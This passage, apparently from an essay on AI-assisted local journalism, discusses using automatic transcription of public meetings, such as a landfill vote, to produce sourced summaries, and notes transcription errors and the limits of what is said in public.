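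An assistant that reads public records directly could work without a newsroom. Waldman suggests using automatic transcription to cover many more public meetings, but gives no trial results. For the landfill vote, the minutes might record only the motion and the 4–3 result, while a transcript would include the residents' complaints about their wells. A summary based on the transcript would be less likely to be one-sided, and the assistant could link each statement to its place in the recording.

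Transcription software can get names wrong and may have trouble telling speakers apart when several talk at once. Researchers could measure these errors by sending reporters to a sample of meetings and comparing their accounts with the assistant's summaries, fact by fact. Even a perfect transcript would contain only what people chose to say in public. If a landfill operator promised thirty jobs, the assistant could report the promise accurately, but someone would still have to find out how many jobs the operator's last expansion created.
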